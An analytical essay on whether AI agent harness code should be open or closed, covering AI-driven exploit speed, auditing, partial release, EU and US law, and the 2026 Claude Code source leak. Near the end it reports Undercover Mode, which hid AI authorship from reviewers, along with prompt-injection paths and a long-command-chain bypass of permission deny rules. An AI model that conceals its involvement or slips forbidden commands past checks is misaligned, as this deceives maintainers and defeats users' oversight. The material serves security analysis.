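People who want developers to keep agent code closed make four arguments: attackers read published code too, anyone can edit out a safeguard, nobody can recall a published copy, and the developer can no longer see who runs the agent or what they use it for. The argument about attackers has become much more pressing in 2026 because AI tools now find and exploit flaws quickly, though these tools threaten closed programs too. The other three arguments featured in an earlier debate about model weights, and they are weaker for agent code as long as a provider still controls the model.

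### Attackers read the code too

In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code after five years as an open-source company. Cal.com doesn't develop agents, but its reasoning would apply to almost any application. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, compared open source to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". He wrote that exploiting an application used to take a skilled hacker and a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI model search public code systematically for vulnerabilities. His example was a 27-year-old bug in "the BSD kernel". It's FOSS pointed out that the bug was in OpenBSD, whose developers have since fixed it.

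The argument has three premises:

- The code contains flaws that its developer hasn't found.
- Reading the source makes those flaws much cheaper to find than testing the program from outside.
- Attackers will exploit them before the developer can write a fix and users can install it.

Withholding agent code would achieve little if the code gave attackers little help, and publishing it would be better on balance if defenders were usually faster than attackers.

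Cal.com's press release, *Open source is collapsing under AI-powered threats* (2026), cites Huzaifa Ahmad, the head of Hex Security, who says open-source applications are 5 to 10 times easier to exploit than closed ones. The release gives no data or method for this figure, so it's best treated as his opinion.

### From a public clue to a working exploit

There is better evidence on how quickly attackers can exploit a published fix. An attacker can compare the code before and after the fix to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated. Until recently, few people had the expertise to do this. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits for eight of them without human help. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* puts the cost at roughly $2,000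 per exploit. Anthropic's public models built fewer exploits, and only after the company had turned off their safeguards.

According to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*, the first exploit was ready within an hour of the patch becoming available, 18 days before the Firefox release containing the patch. Even careful users would have been exposed, because they had no update to install.

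This is probably the best evidence that openness itself, and not just slow patching, can put users at risk. When an open project adds a fix to its public repository before releasing it, outsiders can find clues to the flaw before users get the fix. A closed developer can ship the fix before outsiders see any such clues. Open projects can also prepare security fixes in private, but then outsiders can't review the most sensitive changes until they ship.

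Maintainers report similar speed outside the laboratory. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, shared a security patch for discussion and saw probes for that kind of flaw on his website within about ten minutes. Willison (2026) recounts in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that discussing a fix normally takes a few days, and that a release within a week or two used to be reasonable. A probe isn't a successful attack, but Madhavapeddy also found that his own agents could locate the flaw from only a rough description. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes his conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems.

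Many projects rely on embargoes, in which people who know about a flaw keep quiet until a fix is ready. An embargo is hard to keep when the fix is public. Jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, describes a Linux kernel flaw that a researcher disclosed in May 2026 after seeing a commit that fixed it and that others had already noticed. Jeremy Stanley, in a mailing list post archived by Openwall (2026), was tempted to give up embargoes for any flaw found with a language model, assuming others could find it just as easily.

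Two cases involve software for building agents. In March 2026, the developers of Langflow, a popular open-source tool with a visual editor, disclosed a flaw that let anyone run code on an exposed server with a single request. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the security company Sysdig, reports that attackers tried to exploit the flaw about 20 hours after the public advisory, although nobody had published a working exploit. Some extracted passwords and keys from Sysdig's decoy servers. In May, a scanner began looking for a flaw in PraisonAI, a smaller open-source agent framework, less than four hours after the flaw was disclosed. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) notes that the scanner only requested a list of agents and didn't try to run any.

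Sysdig sells tools for detecting attacks, so it has an interest in findings like this, but the timings are specific and plausible. According to Sysdig, the median organisation takes about 20 days to install a patch, which would have left it exposed to Langflow attacks for around 19 days.

The Langflow and PraisonAI cases are weaker evidence for keeping code closed. Sysdig thinks the Langflow attackers worked directly from the advisory, which named the vulnerable address and explained the flaw. A closed developer that published an equally detailed advisory would give attackers the same help. Langflow and PraisonAI also run as servers that accept requests over a network, whereas attackers usually have to reach a command-line agent indirectly, such as by hiding instructions in a web page it reads.

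Published permission rules could make that kind of attack easier. An attacker could look for a destructive command that the rules don't cover and test it on a local copy of the harness before planting the instruction. With a closed agent, the attacker would have to find the gap by trial and error, which is slower but still possible, since anyone can install the product.

### What closing the code hides

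Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, published a reply to Cal.com that accepts much of the threat but rejects closing the code as the remedy. It argues that AI tools can find flaws in compiled programs and online services without seeing the source, so closing the code mainly reduces the number of defenders who can inspect it.

Anthropic's own experiment supports the point about compiled programs, since Mythos Preview didn't need source code to write working attacks. The company also tested the model on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source is closed. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026), the model received the compiled files from before and after each patch, along with public debugging data that links function names to their locations. It produced eight complete attacks, each of which gave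 an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Its success rate was 38 per cent for the Windows patches, compared with 44 per cent for Firefox, but the two targets are too different for that gap to measure how much source code helps.

Cal.com could still be right about its own product. Its production code runs on its servers, so attackers can't download the compiled version, although Discourse notes that web applications send a good deal of code to the user's browser. Secrecy protects a command-line agent less because the whole client is on the user's disk. Cal.com's argument is therefore weaker for a closed harness than for its own product, and applies best to the parts of an agent that run only on the provider's machines.

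Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Discourse fixed 50 security issues in one monthly release after AI scans lasting several days. An agent must demonstrate each possible flaw a scan finds with a test on a working copy of Discourse before a person looks at it. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, but about $50 on a subscription.

A company that withholds its code can still scan it in the same way, so publication mainly adds defenders from outside the company. Their findings help only if somebody has time to act on them. The maintainer of the file-transfer tool rclone said on Hacker News that his project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something worth looking at. According to the Atlantic Council, as of June Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source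 projects, and 97 of them, or about 6 per cent, had been fixed.

Clubic's *L'IA tue-t-elle vraiment l'open source ?* includes two replies to Cal.com. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, wants maintainers to have the same AI tools as attackers so that they can fix flaws first. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, says that fixing flaws is the bottleneck and finding them never was. If Lindner is right, more scanning could leave a small project worse off, with a longer list of known flaws and no more people to fix them. Anthropic now sends unreviewed AI reports only to projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Google went further and paused its bug bounty for open-source software because of a rise in automated reports, most of them invalid (Kelly, 2026, *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*).

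The case for withholding is thus strongest for a small team that can't keep up with reports, and weakest for a company like OpenAI or Google. (The security engineer Ross Anderson argued that, under idealised assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally, so practical differences like these decide the matter.)

### Arguments inherited from the debate about weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the best-known general case for withholding in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They used "open-source" to mean that a model's architecture and weights are public, so several of their arguments don't apply to a harness that calls a closed model.

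| Argument in Seger and colleagues | What it depends on | Does it apply to a published harness with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Users can delete a safety filter | Control of the code that runs the filter | Yes, for client-side safeguards |
| Users can retrain the model to remove refusals or add dangerous abilities | Access to the weights | No |
| Attackers can use the weights to compute text that defeats safeguards, even in other companies' models | Access to the weights | No |
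| Flaws are hard to locate and fix completely | How models work | Mostly no; a flaw in a permission check is an ordinary bug |
| Nobody can withdraw a release | Copies outside the developer's control | Yes, but the provider can still cut off the model |
| Fixes may never reach modified copies | The choices of other developers and users | Yes |
| The developer can't monitor use | Running the model without its provider | Only in part, since the provider still receives every request |

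Seger and colleagues also conceded that openness usually favours defenders in ordinary software, because patches are fairly easy to write, tend to solve the problem completely, and reach users through automatic updates. A harness is ordinary software, so this part of their paper supports publishing its code. However, they acknowledged that developers who build on open-source code often fail to install updates, which mattered less when attackers needed weeks to write an exploit.

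**Anyone can edit out a safeguard.** This argument assumes that the safeguard runs in code the user controls, that removing it takes little skill, and that it would otherwise have prevented harm. Seger and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter a user could remove by deleting one line of code. The filter was part of the program around the model, much as an approval prompt is part of an agent's harness.

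But the Stable Diffusion filter restricted what users could make, whereas someone who removes an approval prompt, or turns it off in a closed agent's settings, usually risks their own files. The argument is more convincing when editing the code puts someone else at risk, such as when a company removes the checks from a fork and runs it on its customers' data. It also applies to criminals who want an agent to work unattended, although they could write a basic harness themselves.

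**A developer can't reliably take back code it has published.** If serious harms may come to light only after release, that is a reason to keep the code closed at first, since the developer can still publish it later. This argument assumes that the developer would want to withdraw the code once it learned of the harm, and that withdrawing a closed version would work.

Developers can take back little of the code they have published. When Cal.com closed its source, people who had copied the public code kept their copies. The company could still protect its newer work, because its production version had already diverged from the public one and included major rewrites of authentication and data handling.

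An agent's developer has more control if it also supplies the model, as Google showed when it ended Gemini CLI's consumer service. But the developer still can't force a safety change on forks, and Seger and colleagues observe that users have less reason to accept an update that removes something they want. For example, if an update adds an approval prompt, users who find prompts tiresome could move to a fork that never adds it.

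**Once the code is published, the developer can no longer see who runs the agent or for what.** This argument assumes that the developer monitors use, that it would act on what it saw, and that nobody else could do the same. Even some opponents of withholding accept the argument for models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which favours open release by default, grants that keeping models closed lets companies watch for malicious use and suspend unauthorised users, such as the Chinese military.

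If the harness is published but the model is closed, the model's provider can still do both, even if a fork has removed the harness developer's telemetry. But that lasts only until the user switches models. When Claude Fable refused to help Madhavapeddy test his flaw, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. His purpose was defensive, but an attacker could do the same. If the attacker ran the second model on their own hardware, no provider would see the requests.

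### Safety reasons and trade secrets

Companies also keep code closed to stop competitors from copying it. This is a legitimate reason but not a safety one, and a company that has both kinds of reason can truthfully mention only safety.

Cal.com had some reason to worry about security. In January 2026, three months before the company closed its code, OSV's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026) recorded a flaw that let an attacker take over any user's account and gave it the maximum severity score of 10. But the company's press release also suggests a financial motive. In it, Pumfleet says that Cal.com wants to be "a scheduling company, not a cybersecurity company", which is partly a statement about where it wants to spend its money.

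Discourse suspects that security is a convenient justification for a business decision. It says that a well-funded competitor can copy an open product and sell a hosted version at half the price, and that investors ask why a company is giving away what they paid for. Discourse offers no inside evidence that Cal.com thought this way, and it has commercial reasons to advertise that it is staying open.

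Outsiders can't easily tell the security motive from the commercial one because both lead to the same actions. Cal.com released Cal.diy, a separate version for hobbyists, under a permissive licence. Keeping the production code out of that version denies attackers a guide to the live service and denies competitors the most valuable parts of the product. The commercial motive may be even stronger for an agent developer, since OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a better harness can nearly triple a model's score.

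Outsiders can inspect published safeguards regardless of why the company published them. When a company says it withholds code for safety, outsiders usually can't see the evidence that would test that claim, such as how many serious flaws the code contains and how quickly the company fixes them. A company could make its reason more credible by naming the conditions under which it would publish again. Pumfleet hopes that Cal.com can return to open source "as the security landscape evolves", but he doesn't say what would have to change.

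## The case for auditor access and partial release

A company can show its agent's code to a few outsiders without publishing it, or publish only part of it. People who favour these arrangements argue that most of the safety benefit of publication comes from a small number of competent readers, so a developer could get much of that benefit without giving everyone the code. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on who picks the readers and what they are free to report. Legal support for such access is also limited. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, but its law doesn't mention agent code.

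### Letting chosen auditors read the code

Structured access means giving code or systems to chosen people under conditions, without publishing anything. Suppose the developer of a closed agent claims that it always asks before deleting a file, and hires an auditor to check. The audit could go like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the exact claim and on the version of the agent to examine.
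2. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and reads the source code on a computer that the developer controls.
3. The auditor checks every path to a deletion, as an outsider could with published code.
4. The auditor compiles the source and compares the result with the program that customers install.
5. The auditor writes a report. The developer fixes the flaws and publishes the report with its trade secrets blacked out.

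The auditor sees the code and must keep it confidential. The developer must hand over everything relevant and sees all the findings, while everyone else sees an edited report.

Auditor access meets the objection that black-box tests are not enough, and it can reveal more than publication does. An auditor inside the company can examine the misuse classifier on the provider's servers, the records of past incidents and the results of unpublished tests. Publishing a harness exposes none of these. A trusted auditor is much more useful than a public repository for questions such as whether the provider really suspends accounts that its classifier flags.

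The fourth step is probably the easiest to skip, and without it the audit may describe a program that nobody runs. Audits also go out of date. Socket's *@openai/codex-security*, a page that tracks one of OpenAI's packages, lists 15 versions of a tool that the company released only in July 2026. An annual audit of a program like that would cover one version and miss the others. With published code, an outsider can at least compare each new version with the last one that somebody checked.

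### An open client with the model kept on the server

The same OpenAI tool, Codex Security, is a good example of partial release. It is an agent that scans a codebase for vulnerabilities, tries to reproduce them and proposes patches. OpenAI published its command-line client and software development kit under the Apache 2.0 licence, but OpenAI's *Introducing the Open-Source Codex Security CLI* says that both "are in beta and require access". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*, called this "Open wrapper, gated engine". Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, criticised the release as "distribution, not openness" in *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path*.

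A scan starts on the user's machine. The client takes the folder or code changes the user wants to check and builds a prompt directing Codex to follow a set of scanning instructions. The model runs on a server and returns tool calls, which the client carries out locally. At the end, the client checks that the scan produced findings, a record of what it covered and a report.

Ashley said that OpenAI's servers hold the model, the logic for sorting findings and the billing relationship. But Trilogy AI's *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI* (2026) examined the repository and found that the public package includes the scanning instructions and output formats. An outsider can therefore read much of the method but can't see how the model arrives at a particular finding.

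OpenAI keeps its safeguards against misuse outside the client. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, users who do high-risk security work need separate approval, and automated classifiers look for suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company may reroute a flagged request to an older model, GPT-5.2. The main advantage of this arrangement is that nobody can remove these protections by editing the client. Outsiders can inspect the code that acts on the user's files, while OpenAI retains control of the capabilities that could harm other people.

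However, the gate protects OpenAI's models, not the scanning method. OpenAI's *Codex Security TypeScript SDK* shows users how to point the client at another provider, and the package's readme has sample commands for running scans with Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI's classifiers don't screen requests sent to another company's model. The documentation still lists access to Codex Security as a requirement for running a scan, so it isn't clear how strictly OpenAI controls this route. But if any of the checks are in the client, a fork can leave them out. A weaker model may well produce worse results, but a developer who relies on this kind of partial release should assume that people will connect the published code to someone else's server.

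Partial release can also fail the user. Trilogy AI points out that a team can keep and modify the client and still lose the ability to scan if OpenAI changes the team's access. A more immediate risk is to the user's own machine. OpenAI warns that the development kit runs with the user's full operating-system permissions, never pauses for approval, and has no configuration option that restricts which files a scan can reach. Because the client is open, a cautious company could write a stricter version, which it could not do with a closed client.

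### Release in tiers

The third arrangement bases how much is released on an assessment of risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a version of this for open model weights. Only some of its reasoning carries over to agent code, which it does not address.

In their scheme, government AI safety institutes work out risk thresholds and testing methods, and developers assess each model against them before release. What happens next depends on the result:

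- Most models could still have an open release.
- A model that exceeds the thresholds but has clear scientific value could go only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work this way, and hold their users to security standards.
- Other researchers could work with a model in a controlled environment without ever getting its weights.
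- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

The scheme is a response to inconsistency between companies. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published the weights of R1, which outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests, but the example shows the weakness of letting each company set its own thresholds. If one developer holds back a model and a competitor publishes a similar one, the first developer's caution achieves very little.

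Part of the argument also applies to a harness, since nobody can recall published code and it makes sense to assess the risk before publishing. Capability thresholds are harder to apply, because a harness can do nothing without a model. A developer could instead run the same model in an existing public harness and in its own new one, then treat the difference in dangerous abilities as the risk that publication would add. The difference could be large, given how much OpenAI's harness raised its model's score on ARC-AGI-3.

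A developer might then release different parts of a harness in different tiers. It could publish the sandbox and the permission checks, which should stay secure even when their code is public, show its detection rules only to auditors, and delay any feature that makes the agent much better at attacking computers. This is an extrapolation that Özcan and colleagues do not propose, and it would be awkward in practice because the parts of a harness depend on one another.

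Tiered release fails if the developer grades its own product too leniently, or if someone in a restricted tier passes the material on. A licence then offers little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but users in China allegedly used them for military purposes. Restricted tiers also cost money to run, because they need vetting, monitoring and secure computers, and a volunteer project has no budget for these.

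### What American laws and pledges require

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the most detailed audit rules so far. It applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

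The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

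The auditor's access to agent code depends on what counts as necessary for the audit. The audit examines whether the company has followed its own published safety framework, which must address, among other risks, the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. Suppose the company promises in its framework that internal coding agents can't switch off their own logs. An auditor could fairly argue that checking this requires reading the harness code. The company could reply that its policies and test results are enough, and the audit provisions don't specify who would settle the disagreement.

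The Act wouldn't cover most agents in any case. A company that builds a harness around another company's model doesn't train a frontier model, so the audit requirement doesn't apply to it. The Act also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident. An agent that deletes two years of someone's videos causes harm far below that threshold.

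California and New York had no comparable requirement in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Two California bills would instead regulate auditors and certifiers. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. It would not require any company to be audited, so it would give nobody a new right to read agent code. SB 813 in its original form would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and developers with a certificate would gain some protection from lawsuits. Each body would write its own rules, which would determine whether its certifiers read the harness. Legislators later amended both bills, so these versions show the approach but not the final wording.

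DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft "Great American AI Act". The bill would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, though the developers would still hire them.

The companies' own promises are less definite. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to embedding outside evaluators within it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator would presumably find it easier to read harness code than a visiting auditor, because the people who write it would be nearby. But this depends on the terms each company agrees with its evaluators, and a pledge gives them no legal right of access.

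Later that month President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could do what those three headings call for without showing its auditor any source code.

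### How EU law treats published code

The three relevant European laws mostly exempt people who publish code for free, but apply to them when money or serious risk is involved.

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, practices the Act bans, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must let people know they are talking to a machine. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, developers also lose the exemption if they charge for the software or make money from it in other ways, such as paid support. OpenAI gives away the Codex harness but sells access to the model behind it, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts as making money from the harness.

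An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to be high-risk, but it probably becomes so if someone adapts it to screen job applicants. Under Article 25, the person who changed its purpose then takes on the duties of a provider. Companies that supply components for high-risk systems must normally agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. Article 25 exempts people who publish components under a free licence, so the original developer of a harness published this way would not have to make such an agreement.

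The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software that companies supply commercially, and most of its duties start in December 2027. Manufacturers must design products securely, handle vulnerabilities and provide updates. The Act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents, but the authorities can't fine them. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the agent goose, looks like a steward. OpenAI and Google probably count as manufacturers of their open agents, because they use the software to sell another service.

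The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

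### Who answers for a modified agent

If someone removes the confirmation prompt for deleting files from an open harness and shares the modified version, how the rules above apply depends mainly on who that person is.

| Who modified the agent | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer who publishes a free fork | Exempt, outside the three exceptions | No duties | Excluded |
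| A foundation that supports a free fork for business use | Exempt, outside the three exceptions | Steward's duties, no fines | Excluded if the activity is non-commercial |
| A company that sells a fork | Provider's duties where the Act sets any | Manufacturer's duties | Liable as manufacturer |
| A user who edits a private copy | None for personal use | No duties | Nobody to claim from for the edit |

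The company that sells a fork is answerable under all three laws, which seems right, since it chose to remove the check and profited from the product. But if the volunteer's free fork deletes a user's folder, the directive gives the user no claim against the volunteer. The original developer can defend itself by showing that the defect didn't exist in the version it released. The user might still sue the volunteer for negligence under national law, but would have to prove fault, and the volunteer may be anonymous or have no money.

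Even a claim against a company could fail, because the directive covers the loss of data only if the owner doesn't use it for professional purposes. A freelance editor who loses two years of finished videos to a defective agent could not claim against its seller under this law, though a hobbyist could.

This gap results from protecting volunteers, and there is a good case for accepting it. If students who shared modified agents had to insure against every accident, few would share anything, and there would be less of the outside inspection that publication is supposed to bring. But the gap means that EU law assigns responsibility least clearly where agents are easiest to modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view of agents in general, finding that responsibility is spread across developers,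 deployers, cloud providers and open-source communities, none of which can make agents safe alone.

The directive also creates a kind of structured access after harm has occurred. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This could include the source code of a harness that the company has never shown to anyone. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

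### Objections from both sides

Supporters of publication distrust auditors whom the developer chooses and pays, and experimental evidence supports their suspicion. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

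The Illinois General Assembly dealt with part of this problem by barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and barring fees that depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope for next year's contract. Licensing, as in the federal draft, would remove incompetent auditors without changing that incentive. Random assignment and central payment would probably do more to reduce it. However, judging a large codebase is harder than reading a pollution meter, and there may be too few qualified people to assign.

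Another complaint is that auditors often can't publish what they find. Under the Illinois law, the developer can impose confidentiality and redact the report, and even the state's emergency agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy. Defenders of the law can answer that the report must describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, and that the developer must generally explain the character of each redaction and the reason for it. If those parts are not redacted, readers will at least learn whether the auditor examined the harness.

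Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a different remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They wanted companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith, so that outsiders could scrutinize those systems without an invitation. This would protect researchers who test a closed agent, but it wouldn't give them the source code.

People who want to keep code closed worry that code shared with selected people will leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. An auditor who finds an unfixed flaw in a widely used harness also has information that criminals would pay for, and each additional auditor is another person who could lose or sell it.

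Letting auditors inspect files on the developer's premises, without copying them, makes a leak on the LLaMA scale much less likely. Auditors could still remember a flaw, so the developer also needs to fix flaws quickly. A leaked harness would do less damage than leaked weights, since the provider would still control the model. Keeping auditors out also doesn't guarantee secrecy. Claude Code's source got out in March 2026 because of Anthropic's own mistake.

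## What followed when Claude Code's source leaked in 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, about 512,000 lines in 1,906 files. The leak tested predictions from both sides of the debate on a widely used agent. Supporters of publication would expect outsiders to find flaws and undisclosed behaviour, and outsiders did report a serious flaw within two days. Supporters of withholding would expect attackers to exploit the code, people to strip out its safeguards, and the developer to be unable to get it back. A copy with safeguards stripped out appeared even before the flaw was reported, and Anthropic never got the code back, but the early coverage names no attack that depended on having read it.

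### How the code got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The code is normally minified, meaning that a tool has shrunk it by removing comments and shortening names. Version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that links minified code back to the original. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, the map pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage, where anyone could download it. The company's build tool creates source maps by default, and Anthropic had not excluded them from the package.

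The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file and posted about it on X at about 4:23 UTC. Anthropic withdrew the version, and its *Changelog* (2026) skips from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89. A spokesperson told Axios that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials (*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). The company promised measures to prevent a repeat. It had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source, according to Fortune (2026).

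The leak revealed less than its size suggests. People could already read the minified program with enough patience, and a commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that it contained the prompts in plain text. The leak added the original names, comments and folder structure, along with some code that the build process removes before release. It did not include the model's weights or training data. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*, Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium compares the leaked material to an "operational blueprint" of how the current version should work.

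### Takedown notices and rewrites

Late that day Anthropic sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that lets copyright owners demand the removal of copies. The notice named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks, but GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories. According to an Ars Technica article reposted on chat.macaw.me, GitHub said Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original.

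Many of the 8,100 repositories contained no leaked code. They were forks of a public repository that Anthropic maintains for bug reports and fixes, and GitHub treated them as part of the same network. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes one whose owner had only edited a skill, a set of instructions for the agent. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said the wider takedown was unintentional. Anthropic then withdrew most of the notice. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reposts a PC Mag article, reports that the remaining notice covered one repository and 96 forks.

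The 8,100 figure therefore doesn't indicate how many copies of the leaked code existed. Reported fork counts conflict, so it's safer to say only that the code spread to many repositories within hours.

Programmers also used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages. One wrote on GitHub that the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to Slashdot. SecurityWeek attributes one reconstruction to Sigrid Jin, a student at the University of British Columbia, and Yeachan Heo. It quotes a Yahoo report that the work took them a few hours using ten OpenClaw agents.

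It is unclear how far copyright law would help Anthropic against the rewrites. Copyright protects how a program is written more than what it does, but a close translation can still infringe. There is also some doubt about whether the original code is fully protected, because American law requires a human author. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* cites the company's statement that Claude Code wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. VentureBeat reports that the research firm Gartner thinks this weakens the protection, but the question remains unresolved.

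The prediction that nobody can recall exposed code held up well, even though Anthropic was better placed to recover its code than a company that had published under an open licence and changed its mind. Anthropic had never licensed the source to anyone, and it sent its notice the same day.

### What people learned from reading it

A module called Undercover Mode, which applies when Anthropic's staff use Claude Code on public projects, drew the most attention. It instructs the model not to mention internal codenames, unreleased version numbers, company Slack channels or the fact that it is an AI. VentureBeat reports that the module also removes AI credits from the changes staff submit.

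Anthropic has an obvious reason to keep codenames out of public projects. Hiding the AI's involvement is harder to justify, because the volunteers who review changes to those projects may want to know that an AI wrote them. VentureBeat reports that the build process removes Undercover Mode from the version customers receive, so its warning that companies in regulated industries could lose track of AI-written code is unlikely to come true. The removal also means that no test of the official program could have revealed the mode, and outsiders learned of it only because they had the original source code.

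The code also contained 44 feature flags (switches that turn unreleased features on or off). Some features were trivial, such as a virtual pet, which Anthropic released the next day. Another feature, KAIROS, matters more for oversight. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes it as an always-running mode in which the agent acts on things it notices without being asked. An approval prompt does little good if nobody is at the keyboard, so outsiders had a reason to examine KAIROS before any release. But they couldn't tell from the flag whether Anthropic would ever release it, or in what form.

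Other code was meant to stop competitors from training their own models on Claude's output. According to Trend Micro, the harness could add fake tool definitions to its traffic, which would contaminate any training data that a competitor collected. This safeguard violates Kerckhoffs's principle, since a competitor who knows about the fake tools can filter them out. VentureBeat reports that people had already documented workarounds. The loss was mainly commercial and did not make users' files less safe.

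The evidence about telemetry is much weaker. NCT, a small news site, reported "hidden user-behavior tracking" in the code. But the same article gives the flaw reported by Adversa AI an identifier that Adversa's own report doesn't use, and then describes a different kind of attack, so it is not a reliable guide to the leaked code.

Researchers learned most about the permission system. VentureBeat reports that about 2,500 lines of code run 23 checks on every shell command, and that the harness uses three parsers that can interpret the same command differently. Some comments in the source describe shortcuts in the checks that attackers could once have exploited. Jun Zhou of Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, described how an attacker might combine such gaps with an instruction hidden in a project's files. When the harness compressed a long session, the instruction could survive and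 later look to the model like a request from the user. VentureBeat calls these attacks practical but doesn't report a working demonstration.

### The flaw that Adversa AI reported

On 2 April, Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* described a flaw in how Claude Code enforced users' rules forbidding commands. A single shell instruction can chain many commands together, and Claude Code normally checked each one against the rules. If the chain exceeded a fixed number of commands, Claude Code skipped this check and showed an ordinary approval prompt. A forbidden command could then run if the user approved the chain.

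Adversa, which sells security testing for AI systems, tested this on Claude Code. The program refused a forbidden command when it was given alone, but offered to run it at the end of a long chain of harmless ones. An attacker could put such a chain in a project's build instructions and wait for someone to ask the agent to build the project. Adversa argues that the danger is greatest in automated systems, where nobody reads the permission prompt and the program may approve it by default. SecurityWeek quotes Adversa's finding that the model itself refused some obviously malicious commands, although better-disguised ones might have got through.

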